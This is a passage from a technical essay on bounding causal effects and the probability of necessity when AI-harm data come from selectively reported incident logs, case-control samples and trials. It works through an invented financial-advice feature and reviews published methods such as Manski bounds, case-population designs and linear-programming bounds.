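As a middle ground between assuming nothing and assuming that outcomes are missing at random, an analyst can set limits on how likely each outcome was to reach the records. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2020) develop such a method in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, building on earlier work by Peter Aronow and Donald Lee. If every person's chance of entering the sample is between a and b, each sampled person has a weight between 1/b and 1/a, which is the number of people they represent in the population. Giving the largest weights to the people with the highest outcomes and the smallest weights to everyone else produces the highest possible average, and doing the reverse produces the lowest.

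Suppose each user in the company's survey had between a 20% and a 60% chance of replying. Aronow and Lee's method would then put the true share of users who had a loss at between 3.6% and 25%. Tudball and colleagues add constraints based on facts about the whole population, such as the overall response rate or census averages. Adding the survey's 40% response rate narrows the range to between 6.7% and 20%, compared with 4% to 64% in the worst case. They applied the method to UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 volunteers who differ from the general population in education, health and age. A few such constraints were enough to give informative bounds on how education affects income.

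For a log, the true number of losses lies between the number of reports divided by the highest plausible reporting rate and that number divided by the lowest. Suppose the company believes that 5% to 30% of users' losses reach the log, compared with 1% to 4% of non-users' losses. Users are more likely to report because they have a product to complain about.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the log | 3,000 | 560 |
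| Plausible reporting rates | 5% to 30% | 1% to 4% |
| Fewest losses | 3,000 / 0.30 = 10,000 | 560 / 0.04 = 14,000 |
| Most losses | 3,000 / 0.05 = 60,000 | 560 / 0.01 = 56,000 |
| Losses that complete follow-up would show | 30,000 | 28,000 |

The upper figure for users is six times the lower one because the highest plausible reporting rate is six times the lowest, and this ratio would stay the same however many reports the log held. Dividing by the reporting rate also counts every report as a genuine, separate loss. If up to a fifth of the users' reports were false or duplicates, the lower figure would fall from 10,000 losses to 8,000.

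The hard part is justifying the reporting rates. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must exist and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. The pass rates multiply, so if half of cases pass each filter, 1.6% of harms reach the database, but if 70% pass each one, 12% do. Moderate uncertainty about each filter can therefore leave an analyst very unsure about the overall reporting rate.

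Public incident logs are little help in estimating how many harm events went unreported. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines how people halted AI systems that were causing harm, says that nobody knows what share of all incidents its database captures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, says that none of its counts estimates how common such failures are or how risky a vendor is.

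The reporting rate can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing trends in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as the systems become routine. The paper suggests that the second trend is probably much stronger. If the reporting rate fell from 10% to 5% while the number of reports stayed the same, the number of harm events would have doubled.

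Dominitz and Manski suggest assuming a limit on how far non-respondents' preferences differ from respondents', and pollsters can learn something about that difference from past election results. Incident logs have no comparable check, so the limits on the reporting rate are only informed guesses unless somebody audits a sample of people to find out how many losses went unreported.

### What the raw comparison gets wrong

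An analyst who ignored unreported harm events would compare the raw report rates, 1% for users and 0.08% for non-users, and get a misleading ratio of 12.5. The usage-data shortcut for PN would then give (1% − 0.08%) / 1% = 0.92, and the analyst could easily claim in a court filing that the feature caused 92% of users' losses.

On complete records, the same shortcut gave 0.60. The figure from the log is too high because users' losses are five times as likely to be recorded there as non-users' losses.

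The figure of 0.92 has no support, but it could still be right. With complete records and the trial, PN lies between 0.60 and 1, so all the data would fit a population in which the feature caused 92% of users' losses, or one in which it caused 65%. The log provides no reason to prefer the higher figure.

The company can correct the ratio if it knows how many times higher one reporting rate is than the other, even if it knows neither rate. Methods that compare harmed people with one another, which epidemiologists call case-control methods, depend on this. Under the company's assumed limits, users' losses are between 1.25 and 30 times as likely as non-users' to reach the log. Dividing 12.5 by these numbers gives a true ratio between 0.42 and 10. The raw ratio of 12.5 is outside this range, and because the range includes 1, the log does not show which group has the higher risk.

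### Adding the trial

The trial sets an upper limit on both counts, through the same inequalities that test whether two datasets are compatible. These limits narrow the range for users from 10,000–60,000 losses to 10,000–50,000, and the range for non-users from 14,000–56,000 to 14,000–40,000. We can also use the trial to correct the company's guesses about reporting, since at least 6% of users' losses and at least 1.4% of non-users' losses must have reached the log.

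This is still not enough to say how many losses the feature caused. The lower bound on the attributable count is still the total number of losses minus the 40,000 that would have happened without the feature, or zero if that is negative. It was 18,000 with complete records, but with the log, the two groups may have had as few as 10,000 + 14,000 = 24,000 losses, so it is now zero. Users may also have had as many as 50,000 losses, none of which would have happened without the feature. The attributable count is therefore between 0 and 50,000, and PN is between 0 and 1.

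The trial alone gives the same range for the attributable count, so the log and the assumed reporting rates do not narrow it. The share harmed also stays at 1% to 5%.

Better knowledge of the reporting rates would change that. In a dispute, a claimant needs to show that reporting is rare. If no more than 10% of users' losses reached the log, users had at least 30,000 losses, the two groups had at least 44,000 between them, and the feature caused at least 4,000. If, in addition, no more than 2% of non-users' losses reached the log, the minimum caused by the feature rises to 18,000. The company needs to show that reporting is common. If at least 10% of users' losses reached the log, users had no more than 30,000 losses, and the feature cannot have caused more than that. A company that points to how few complaints it receives is assuming that reporting is common, and it should have to produce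 evidence for that assumption.

### When a decision hides the outcome

Sometimes an outcome is missing because somebody's decision prevented it, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while helping a small lender test an algorithm against its loan officers. When an officer and the algorithm disagreed, the repayment record showed which was right only if the officer had approved the loan. If the officer had refused it, there was no loan and so no record.

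The advice feature would have the same problem if it refused some requests, because the company would never see how those users would have fared with the advice.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied the problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's output in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

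The judge makes an error by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or by releasing someone who then misbehaves. We can't count the first kind of error because we never see how someone required to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature. The trial can still show exactly how much the PSA changes the judge's error rate. Random assignment means that the same proportion of each group would behave well if released on a signature. If the PSA raises the share of arrestees who are released and behave well by 3 percentage points, the share required to post bail unnecessarily must fall by 3 points. This assumes that the judge seeing the PSA does not itself change how arrestees behave.

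The researchers also asked how the PSA would do if it replaced the judge. The PSA didn't make the bail decisions for any group in the trial, so the answer is a range. When the PSA is harsher than the judge, the judge releases the person and the outcome is on record. When the PSA is more lenient, the record doesn't show which of them was right. Each such case could move the difference between their error rates in either direction, so the range is twice as wide as the share of these cases. They made up 9.4% of the decisions the judge made without the PSA, so a range based on those decisions alone would be about 19 percentage points wide. Using both groups of the trial narrows the range, because the judge released somewhat different people in each.

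Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the error rate. Used alone, the PSA would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did, even at the most favourable end of the range. Its total error rate was also higher for violent crime. It was not clearly better than the judge at avoiding wrongful releases. The data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 times as bad for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the PSA.

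They gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was also harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models. The PSA results are also provisional, because they come from about 40% of the cases in the full trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. But the study shows that a range can be enough to answer a practical question when the decision-makers mostly agree. It also shows how to test an AI system without letting it make any decisions.

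The study measures mistakes in predicting what people would do if released, not counterfactual harm. Counting the people who committed crimes because of bail would also require knowing how each person would behave under both decisions, which the researchers note takes stronger assumptions.

### A proposal for AI incident databases

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases to estimate how much more often failures lead to harm when a system acts with less human oversight. They recognise that the databases favour conspicuous events. If a fraction ρ of incidents goes unreported, they write, the true difference in how often failures lead to harm lies in an interval that "widens with ρ", but they give no formula for it.

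The formula would have to specify whether ρ is the same for highly automated systems as for others. If it is, the ratio of their reported harm rates is correct even when 99% of incidents go unreported. Otherwise, knowing the overall ρ helps very little. In the advice example, 94% of all losses are missing from the log. If the company knew that figure exactly, it would know that there were 58,000 losses in total. But without knowing how the missing losses were divided between users and non-users, it could conclude only that users' risk was between 0.13 and 239 times that of non-users.

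Srivastava and Sah also recommend the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain away an association. The log's ratio of 12.5 has an E-value of about 24.5, so only a very strong common cause could explain it away. But the E-value is designed for hidden causes of both the exposure and the harm, not for unequal reporting. A fivefold difference in reporting rates was enough to raise the ratio from 2.5 to 12.5, and a 12.5-fold difference would have produced the same ratio even if the feature's users had no extra risk.

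Their proposal would therefore need a separate range of reporting rates for each level of automation. It would also need the number of systems in use at each level, which they list among their data requirements but incident databases do not record.

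## Working from records of harmed people only

An incident log lists people who had the harm event, whom epidemiologists call cases. In the invented company's log, 3,000 of the 3,560 entries, or 84%, concern users of the advice feature. Only 30% of customers use the feature, so its users are overrepresented in the log. Comparing the two percentages requires no trial or follow-up, and for many AI products a log and a usage figure are the only data available.

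### Two kinds of comparison group

Researchers who start from cases need a comparison group. In case-control sampling, they draw it from people who did not have the event, while in case-population sampling they draw it from the whole population, whether or not people had the event. Usage data fit the case-population design because a company knows how many people use a feature long before it knows which of them were harmed.

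Both designs compare the odds of exposure, which is the number of users divided by the number of non-users. A complete log would hold 30,000 users and 28,000 non-users, so the odds would be 1.07.

| Comparison group | Users | Non-users | Odds of use | 1.07 divided by these odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (case-population) | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0.43 | 2.50 |
| People without a loss (case-control) | 270,000 | 672,000 | 0.40 | 2.67 |

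The case-population figure equals the true ratio of the two risks, 10% to 4%, or 2.5. The case-control figure, known as the odds ratio, is slightly too high, and the error grows as the event becomes more common. Risks of 50% and 20% also have a ratio of 2.5, but their odds ratio is 4.

*Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls* (Lancaster and Imbens, 1996) analyses an early version of the case-population design. The controls are "contaminated" because some of them are cases. *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2021) describes it as ironic that this contamination makes the analysis easier. It also warns against assuming that the odds ratio accurately estimates the risk ratio whenever the event is rare. If 1% of the population has the event, and 70% of cases and 10% of non-cases are exposed, the odds ratio is 21 and the risk ratio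 is 19.7.

The two groups must also match in time. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* (2021) distinguishes comparison groups drawn from everyone at the start, from people still free of the event at the end, and from people still at risk when each case occurs. Suppose use of a harmless feature grows from 10% of customers in January to 50% in December. Half of December's cases will be users, and an analyst who compares them with January's usage will conclude that the feature multiplies the risk by nine. Using the usage figure for the day each loss occurred, rather than the day it was reported, avoids this error.

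### Logs that contain only users

The company's log is unusual because it contains 560 losses by non-users. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor include a case only if an AI system played a part, so all their cases are exposed. Without unexposed cases, there is no ratio to calculate, however good the usage data are.

Medical records can have the same flaw. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They kept only patients with a psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes. They judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless,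 such as finding recipes.

Far more than 17 patients with psychosis must have used a chatbot in the more than three years the notes cover, so clinicians evidently write about chatbots mainly when they are worried about them. The 28 cases therefore do not indicate how much more common psychosis is among chatbot users, and Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. They also found that 61% of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients whose use was harmless. They suggest that early psychosis may make people more vulnerable to chatbots, but clinicians may also ask new patients more questions.

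Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar study of Danish psychiatric records, in which notes about potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over time. Increased chatbot use, increased harm or clinicians' growing interest in the subject could each explain the rise. The study covered about 54,000 patients, but the OECD's monitor logged it as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026).

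Records that include cases regardless of cause, such as hospital admissions or missed mortgage payments, are a better starting point. Researchers could then ask about AI use in every case. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask psychiatric patients about their AI use. The patients' answers, combined with a survey of chatbot use in the same area, would make a proper case-population study.

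### Three ways into the sample

Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander (2021), in *Causal bounds for outcome-dependent sampling in observational studies*, derived bounds on the net effect for samples that over-represent people with the event. They describe each situation with a diagram of arrows from causes to effects. In every diagram, the exposure may affect the outcome, and hidden causes may affect both. The diagrams differ in what affects selection, meaning whether a person enters the sample:

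- Only the outcome affects selection. This is the ideal case-control study, in which researchers pick cases and non-cases at random from complete lists.
- The outcome and the hidden causes both affect selection. For example, a study of people who get tested for flu will over-represent those who go to the doctor readily, and they may also be likelier to have had the vaccine.
- The outcome, the hidden causes and the exposure all affect selection. This would happen if having the vaccine itself made people quicker to see a doctor.

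In all three situations, the analyst must know from outside the sample what share of the population it contains. Call this share r.

When selection depends only on the outcome, the share of "mismatched" people determines the bounds. People are mismatched if they were exposed but did not have the event, or had the event without being exposed. In a random sample with a mismatched share m, the net effect lies between −m and 1 − m. In the company's complete usage data, m is 29.8%, which gives the earlier range of −29.8 to +70.2 points.

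In a selected sample, the analyst can see m only among the people selected. Among everyone else, it must lie between a, the share of cases who were unexposed, and b, the share of non-cases who were exposed, because selection has not changed either share. The bounds are therefore:

−[r × m + (1 − r) × max(a, b)] ≤ net effect ≤ 1 − [r × m + (1 − r) × min(a, b)]

If the company drew a very small case-control sample from complete lists, *a* would be 48.3% and *b* would be 28.7%, so the net effect would lie between −48.3 and +71.3 points. If it also knew the overall rate of losses, it could reconstruct the full table and recover the bounds of −29.8 and +70.2 points.

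Once hidden causes affect selection, the people outside the sample could have any mixture of exposures and outcomes, and knowing how common the event is no longer restores the full table. With S=1 for people in the sample, the bounds become:

P(X=1, Y=1, S=1) + P(X=0, Y=0, S=1) − 1 ≤ net effect ≤ 1 − P(X=0, Y=1, S=1) − P(X=1, Y=0, S=1)

This range is always 2 − r wide, because each person in the sample has one unseen potential outcome and each person outside it has two. The range stays the same if exposure also affects selection, because the analyst already assumes nothing about the people outside the sample.

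Gabriel and colleagues applied the bounds to data from a study of vitamin D deficiency and death. In the original random sample, the bounds on the net effect of deficiency on the risk of death were −74 and +26 percentage points. They then selected from this sample so that people with one outcome were somewhat more likely to remain, and recalculated the bounds.

| Share of people selected | Outcome alone affects selection | Hidden causes may also affect it, with or without the exposure |
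|---|---|---|
| 10% | −90 to +89 (179 points wide) | −96 to +94 (190 points) |
| 50% | −82 to +60 (142 points) | −85 to +65 (150 points) |
| 90% | −76 to +33 (109 points) | −76 to +34 (110 points) |

Every range includes zero, and so did these bounds in all 100,000 simulated populations. Some ranges excluded zero when the researchers added an instrument, a variable such as a random offer that affects the outcome only by changing the exposure. The vitamin D study had a possible instrument, a gene mutation, but with half the people selected, using it lowered the upper end of the range only to between +55 and +59 points.

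The company's log is much worse than any of these samples. It contains 0.356% of the population, all of whom had a loss, and users report a larger share of their losses than non-users do. Applied to the log's entries, the formula for hidden causes puts the net effect between −99.7 and +99.9 points, and the usage figures do not narrow that range. To learn anything from the log, the analyst has to make an assumption about the people who use the feature or about how they report losses.

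### A ceiling on the relative risk

Jun and Lee's target is the causal relative risk, P(Y1=1) / P(Y0=1), which is 5% / 4% = 1.25 in the company's trial. Instead of assuming that there are no hidden causes, they make two assumptions about people. The first, monotonicity, is that the exposure never prevents the event. The second, which economists call monotone treatment selection, is that people who choose the exposure would be at least as likely to have the event as people who don't, both if everyone were exposed and if no one were. The second assumption is plausible for financial advice if the people who seek it are those planning to move their money.

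Under these assumptions, the causal relative risk lies between 1 and the odds ratio, and both bounds are sharp. The lower bound follows from monotonicity, and the upper bound from how people choose. If users are the more loss-prone group, their 10% risk is at least as high as the risk if everyone had the feature, and non-users' 4% risk is at most the risk if nobody had it. The causal relative risk therefore cannot exceed 10% / 4% = 2.5. With case-control data, the upper bound would be the odds ratio, which is slightly higher at 2.67.

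The true value, 1.25, is inside this range even though monotonicity fails in the example. With case-population data, the upper bound requires only the assumption about who chooses the feature.

In one application, Jun and Lee combine a survey of 223 members of drug gangs in Rio de Janeiro with census data on 17,175 men and boys aged 10 to 25 in the city's favelas. Among the gang members, 90% were not in school, compared with 46% of the census group. After adjusting for age, race, illiteracy, religion and home ownership, Jun and Lee estimate that being out of school multiplies the chance of joining a gang by at most 15. Allowing for sampling error raises this upper bound to about 24.

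The range starts at 1, so the data are consistent with leaving school having no effect on whether boys join a gang. They don't show that it makes boys 15 times more likely to join. Some members probably left school because they had joined, which would push the upper bound further above the true effect. AI logs need a check for the same problem, since a person may consult a chatbot about a loss or a delusion that has already begun.

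An upper bound is more useful when it is low. In Jun and Lee's other application, which compares students at two Pakistani universities, attending a private school multiplies the chance of getting into the more selective university by at most about 1.2, and almost certainly by less than 2.

### A floor under the probability of necessity

A claimant needs a lower bound on PN, and Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling*, show how to get one from cases and controls. If p is the overall frequency of the event, μ0 is the risk if nobody had the exposure, and η is the share of cases who were exposed, their formula is:

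PN = (p − μ0) / (p × η)

Since p × η is the share of people who were exposed and had the event, this is the lower end of Tian and Pearl's range in different notation. The advance is estimating μ0 without a trial. An analyst who knows p from another source can weight the sample so that cases and controls appear in their true proportions. For example, with 1,000 cases, 1,000 controls and an event that affects 5.8% of people, each case counts as 0.116 of a person and each control as 1.884. The analyst then groups people who are alike on the measured confounders, estimates the risk among the unexposed in each group, and averages those risks over the population.

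The formula requires that no unmeasured cause affects both exposure and outcome, and that selection depends only on the outcome. If monotonicity also holds, the formula gives PN exactly. Otherwise, it gives a lower bound on PN, which is set to zero if the result is negative. With complete records, the result for the example is again 0.60.

For rare events, Sui and colleagues offer a version that doesn't need p. With no confounders to adjust for, it reduces to 1 − 1/odds ratio, which is 0.625 in the example. When the exposure raises the risk, this version is too high, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound. The error is small if unexposed people have a low risk. In the example that risk is 4%, and the estimate is too high by 4% of 0.625, which is 0.025.

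With usage data, the company does not need this approximation. The exact formula also equals [1 − (1 − η) / P(X=0)] / η, and the company knows that P(X=0), the share of people who do not use the feature, is 70%. To adjust for age or income, it would need this share for each age group or income band.

Sui and colleagues applied both versions to a study of severe diarrhoea among young children in The Gambia, Kenya, Mali and Mozambique, with 4,266 cases and 6,000 controls. They assumed an overall frequency of 8%, based on earlier research and expert opinion.

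| Infection | Cases infected | Controls infected | PN, exact formula (95% interval) | PN, rare-event version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptosporidium | 498 | 352 | 0.41 (0.33–0.49) | 0.46 (0.37–0.56) |
| Rotavirus | 752 | 287 | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 0.82 (0.79–0.86) |

Among children with severe diarrhoea, about three-quarters of those infected with rotavirus would not have had the diarrhoea without the infection, compared with about two-fifths of those infected with the parasite Cryptosporidium. Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption, since neither infection is likely to protect a child from diarrhoea. Sui and colleagues describe the two sets of estimates as close, but for rotavirus the rare-event estimate falls outside the exact formula's interval, because an event that affects 8% of children is not rare enough for the approximation.

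Shingaki, Yoshida and Kuroki (2026), in *Evaluation of "Probabilities of Causation" in Case-Control Studies*, obtain a single value for PN without assuming monotonicity, using either two proxy covariates (measured stand-ins for hidden causes) or one proxy and an instrument. The same team's *Identification and Estimation of "Probabilities of Causation" in the Presence of Confounding* (2026) does the same when there is also selection bias. A log would need to include these extra variables for every person in it, and a typical press report doesn't include them.

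### When people who blame the AI report more

In the diarrhoea study, researchers looked for the infections in both sick and healthy children. Nobody checks every financial loss for AI use, and people who blame a chatbot are more likely to report their losses. AI use therefore affects which losses are recorded, and this violates a condition of Sui and colleagues' formula.

Drug safety researchers have worked with this kind of reporting for decades. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared a year of voluntary reports in Germany with cases that hospital emergency departments had recorded systematically. The voluntary reports often involved new drugs and drugs in the news. Patients in these reports were also younger and took a median of two drugs, compared with seven in the emergency department cases, perhaps because it is easier to suspect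 a drug when the patient takes few others. *Torsadogenic Risk of Antipsychotics*, a study of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, warns that official safety alerts may have prompted more reports.

*Pro-Arrhythmic Potential of Oral Antihistamines (H1)* cites research suggesting that publicity does not systematically distort modern reports to the FDA. But those reports all concern drugs, which doctors already know to suspect. An AI incident log is used to compare a much-discussed technology with everything else that might have caused a loss, so I expect publicity to distort AI logs more.

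Extra reporting by users raises the log's ratio and with it Jun and Lee's ceiling, which is then less useful but still holds. Sui and colleagues' formula, applied to the log and the usage data, gives the same inflated 0.92 for PN as the earlier shortcut, and a floor that is too high can be false. A company could therefore quote the log's ceiling with some confidence, but a claimant could not safely quote its floor. If users were instead too embarrassed to admit taking a chatbot's advice, the ceiling could be too low, and the floor would be the safer bound to quote.

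Like the EU's mandatory reports, the log may also over-represent losses that the system caused. If the feature caused 18,000 of the users' 30,000 losses, and 15% of those reached the log compared with 2.5% of the other 12,000, the log would contain 2,700 user losses that the feature caused and 300 that it did not. Investigators who made no mistakes would then find that the feature caused 90% of the users' logged losses, although it caused only 60% of all their losses.

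### How unequal would reporting have to be?

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting rates can still calculate how far apart they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Let k be the users' reporting rate divided by the non-users'. The true ratio of risks is then 12.5 / k. If there is no confounding, PN is at least 1 − k / 12.5, and equals it under monotonicity.

| Users' reporting rate ÷ non-users' (k) | True ratio of risks | Lower bound on PN |
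|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 (the true value in the example) | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 12.5 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting would have to differ 12.5-fold to explain the whole ratio. But a claimant who must show that the feature more likely than not caused the loss needs a PN above one half, and the log is enough to establish that only if reporting differs less than 6.25-fold. For any log of this kind, the reporting difference needed to explain the whole ratio equals the ratio itself, and the claimant's threshold is half of it. If reporting differs 6.25-fold or more, PN may still exceed one half, because the table gives only lower bounds, but the log is not enough to establish it.

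Confounding and false reports lower these thresholds. If users would have had 1.5 times the non-users' risk even without the feature, the claimant's threshold would fall from 6.25 to about 4.2. If instead a fifth of the users' reports were false, the log's ratio would fall to 10 and the thresholds to 10 and 5. *Robust and Efficient Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Case Pools* (Dai and Chen, 2026) offers a way to handle false cases when researchers can verify only a small subset. The method predicts which of the other cases are genuine and then corrects for bias in those predictions.

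Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, applied similar reasoning to a Brazilian study of the Zika virus and microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1, but it missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Under the assumptions they chose to try, this omission could have inflated the ratio by a factor of at most 1.51, leaving it at about 48. To explain away the whole result, an unmeasured factor such as poor access to medical care would need 16.6-fold associations with both microcephaly and inclusion in the study, among both infected and uninfected women, which they reasonably considered implausible.

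A 12.5-fold gap in reporting is much easier to believe. It would arise if one in eight users with a loss complained to the company, compared with one in a hundred non-users with a loss. The company's assumed reporting rates and the trial together put the gap between 1.5 and about 21, so both thresholds are still possible. The company could measure the gap by finding losses in bank records and checking what share from each group appeared in its log.

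## Computing bounds from several datasets, with their sampling error

A company may have a trial, usage data, an incident log and an audit of how many losses the log records. Probably no existing formula fits that exact combination, but a computer can calculate the bounds directly.

### Response types as unknowns

The method extends the linear programme behind Tian and Pearl's formulas. In the advice example, the programme has eight unknowns, which are the shares of the four response types among users and non-users. Each dataset adds equations that these shares must satisfy.

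| Source | Equation, as a share of all million people |
|---|---|
| Users with a loss | Harmed users + users harmed either way = 3% |
| Users without a loss | Spared users + safe users = 27% |
| Non-users with a loss | Spared non-users + non-users harmed either way = 2.8% |
| Non-users without a loss | Harmed non-users + safe non-users = 67.2% |
| Trial, with the feature | Everyone harmed + everyone harmed either way = 5% |
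| Trial, without the feature | Everyone spared + everyone harmed either way = 4% |

Many populations fit these six equations, and the share of people harmed in them again ranges from 1.8% to 5.0%. The programme is linear because the equations and the share harmed are all plain sums, and a laptop solves it almost instantly.

The log's counts enter the programme as inequalities. Suppose the company has no complete follow-up outside the trial, but an audit shows that the log captures between 8% and 12% of users' losses and between 1.5% and 2.5% of non-users' losses. The 3,000 user reports then imply 25,000 to 37,500 losses, and the 560 non-user reports imply about 22,400 to 37,300. When these limits replace the first four equations, the programme gives bounds of 7,400 and 37,500 on the attributable count, compared with 0 and 50,000 without the audit.

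Bounding PN takes an extra step when the number of users' losses is uncertain, because PN is then one unknown divided by another. A standard change of variables turns the problem back into a linear programme, and the audit gives a PN of at least 0.30. If the datasets contradict each other, the solver reports that the problem has no solution.

### When the programme stops being linear

The bounds are harder to compute when the analyst assumes separate hidden causes. Suppose the company showed its offer of financial advice mainly to active traders. A taste for trading then affects both who sees the offer and who has a loss, while trust in computers affects both who uses the feature and who has a loss. If the two traits are independent, the share of people with both is the product of the two shares. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, so the problem becomes a polynomial programme.

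Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, show that this approach works for any causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. A hidden cause, whatever it is, matters only through the responses it produces. Because there are finitely many possible responses, the analyst can replace even a continuous hidden cause, such as wealth, with a variable that has a fixed number of states. With yes-or-no variables for the offer, use and loss, each of the two hidden causes needs 32 states. The minimum and maximum of the resulting programme are sharp bounds.

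Solving it can take exponentially long, so they also offer an approximation. They put a prior distribution on the unknowns, draw thousands of populations that are plausible given the data, and report the spread of the answers. In one test, they filtered records from the International Stroke Trial to create 1,000 records with hidden confounding. The target was the average outcome on a four-level health scale if everyone received aspirin alone, known to be 1.34. Their method gave a range of 0.44 to 2.32, while simpler bounds gave 0.31 to 2.87.

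They report 100% intervals because a 95% interval from the same draws could exclude part of the range that the prior, and not the data, made unlikely.

An analyst can avoid the harder problem by dropping the assumption that the hidden causes are independent and instead modelling a single hidden cause that affects every variable. The programme is then linear again, and the range is still valid, though it may be wider.

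### Formulas for several versions and graded losses

Linear programmes can also become too large. With n versions of a product and n grades of outcome, Shu and Li count nⁿ × n unknowns, which is 8 when n is 2, 81 when n is 3, 15,625 when n is 5 and 100 billion when n is 10. Their single formula avoids the programme. Deja proves that two simpler lower bounds are sharp for any number of treatments and outcomes. One of them bounds the share of people whose actual outcome would have been the same under a given treatment.

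*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) illustrates such formulas with an invented example. Patients with high blood pressure can take one of three treatments, and the result can be poor, moderate or good. The quantity of interest is the share of patients who would have a good result on treatment 1, a poor result on treatment 2 and a moderate result on treatment 3. A trial assigns 300 patients to each treatment, and another 900 patients choose their own.

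In the trial, 77% do well on treatment 1, 90% do badly on treatment 2 and 74% do moderately on treatment 3. These figures alone put the share between 41% and 74%. The records of free choice narrow it from both sides:

- Only 529 of the 900 patients (59%) had the result that the pattern requires for the treatment they chose. The others cannot fit it, so 59% is the upper end.
- For the lower end, start with the 53.7% who chose treatment 3 and did moderately. They fit the pattern unless treatment 1 would not have gone well for them or treatment 2 would not have gone badly.
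- In the trial, treatment 1 fails to produce a good result in 23% of patients. Patients who chose it and did not do well already account for 22.1 points of that, leaving 0.9 points for everyone else. The same subtraction for treatment 2 leaves 1.9 points.
- At least 53.7 − 0.9 − 1.9 = 50.9% of patients therefore fit the whole pattern.

An older method gave a lower bound of only 43%. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) tightens such bounds further by using data on patients' characteristics and intermediate steps.

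Comparisons among several versions are less informative when harm is rare. Suppose a company wants to know the share of people who would have a loss with its new model but not with its earlier one, and not without any assistant. The risk of loss is 5% with the new model, 6% with the earlier one and 4% without an assistant. The lower bound from a three-way trial is 5 − 6 − 4, which is negative and so counts as zero, and the upper bound is 5%. For each extra version in the comparison, that version's risk is also subtracted when calculating the lower bound.

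### Zaffalon and colleagues' search

Selectively recorded data need a rule for what is missing. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources*, combine such data with trials and ordinary records in one algorithm. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate quantities that nobody observed:

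1. Guess the share of each response type at random.
2. For each record, work out how likely each type is to have produced it, given the current guess.
3. Average those probabilities over all records to get new shares.
4. Repeat until the fit to the data stops improving, then calculate the target quantity from the final shares.
5. Start again from another random guess, and report the smallest and largest results.

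In the advice example, each of the 30,000 users with a loss was either harmed by the feature or would have had a loss anyway. A first guess might be that 5,000 were harmed and 25,000 would have had a loss anyway. This split is consistent with the usage data, so it would stay if there were no other data. But it is inconsistent with the trial data, because it implies 53,000 losses without the feature (25,000 among users and 28,000 among non-users), and the trial data allow only 40,000. Further rounds would move people from one type to the other until the totals agreed. Different first guesses lead to different final populations, and the spread of the resulting answers approximates the range.

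To handle missing records, Zaffalon and colleagues add a selection variable, which equals 1 if a record is visible and 0 if it is not. A missing record gives no information except that it is missing, so the algorithm spreads it over every type that could have produced a missing record. To merge studies, they label each record by whether the person chose the treatment or a trial assigned it. When a trial assigned the treatment, the algorithm ignores what the person would have chosen. They prove that every local maximum of the fit is also a global maximum, so a run that reaches a maximum ends with a population that reproduces the data, if one exists.

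They tried the algorithm on Mueller and Pearl's drug example, with 300 runs for each combination of data. The target is the share of patients the drug would save. The last column gives the answer from simple arithmetic, using the trial results for each sex when the data include a trial.

| Data | Published range | Range by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Records of patients who chose for themselves | 0.00–0.43 | 0.00–0.43 |
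| The same, with half the records missing | 0.00–0.73 | 0.00–0.64 |
| Complete records and the trial | 0.32–0.42 | 0.38 |
| Half the records and the trial | 0.27–0.53 | 0.28–0.49 |
| The same, if the two groups may differ in their mix of men and women | 0.20–0.54 | Within 0.28–0.49 |

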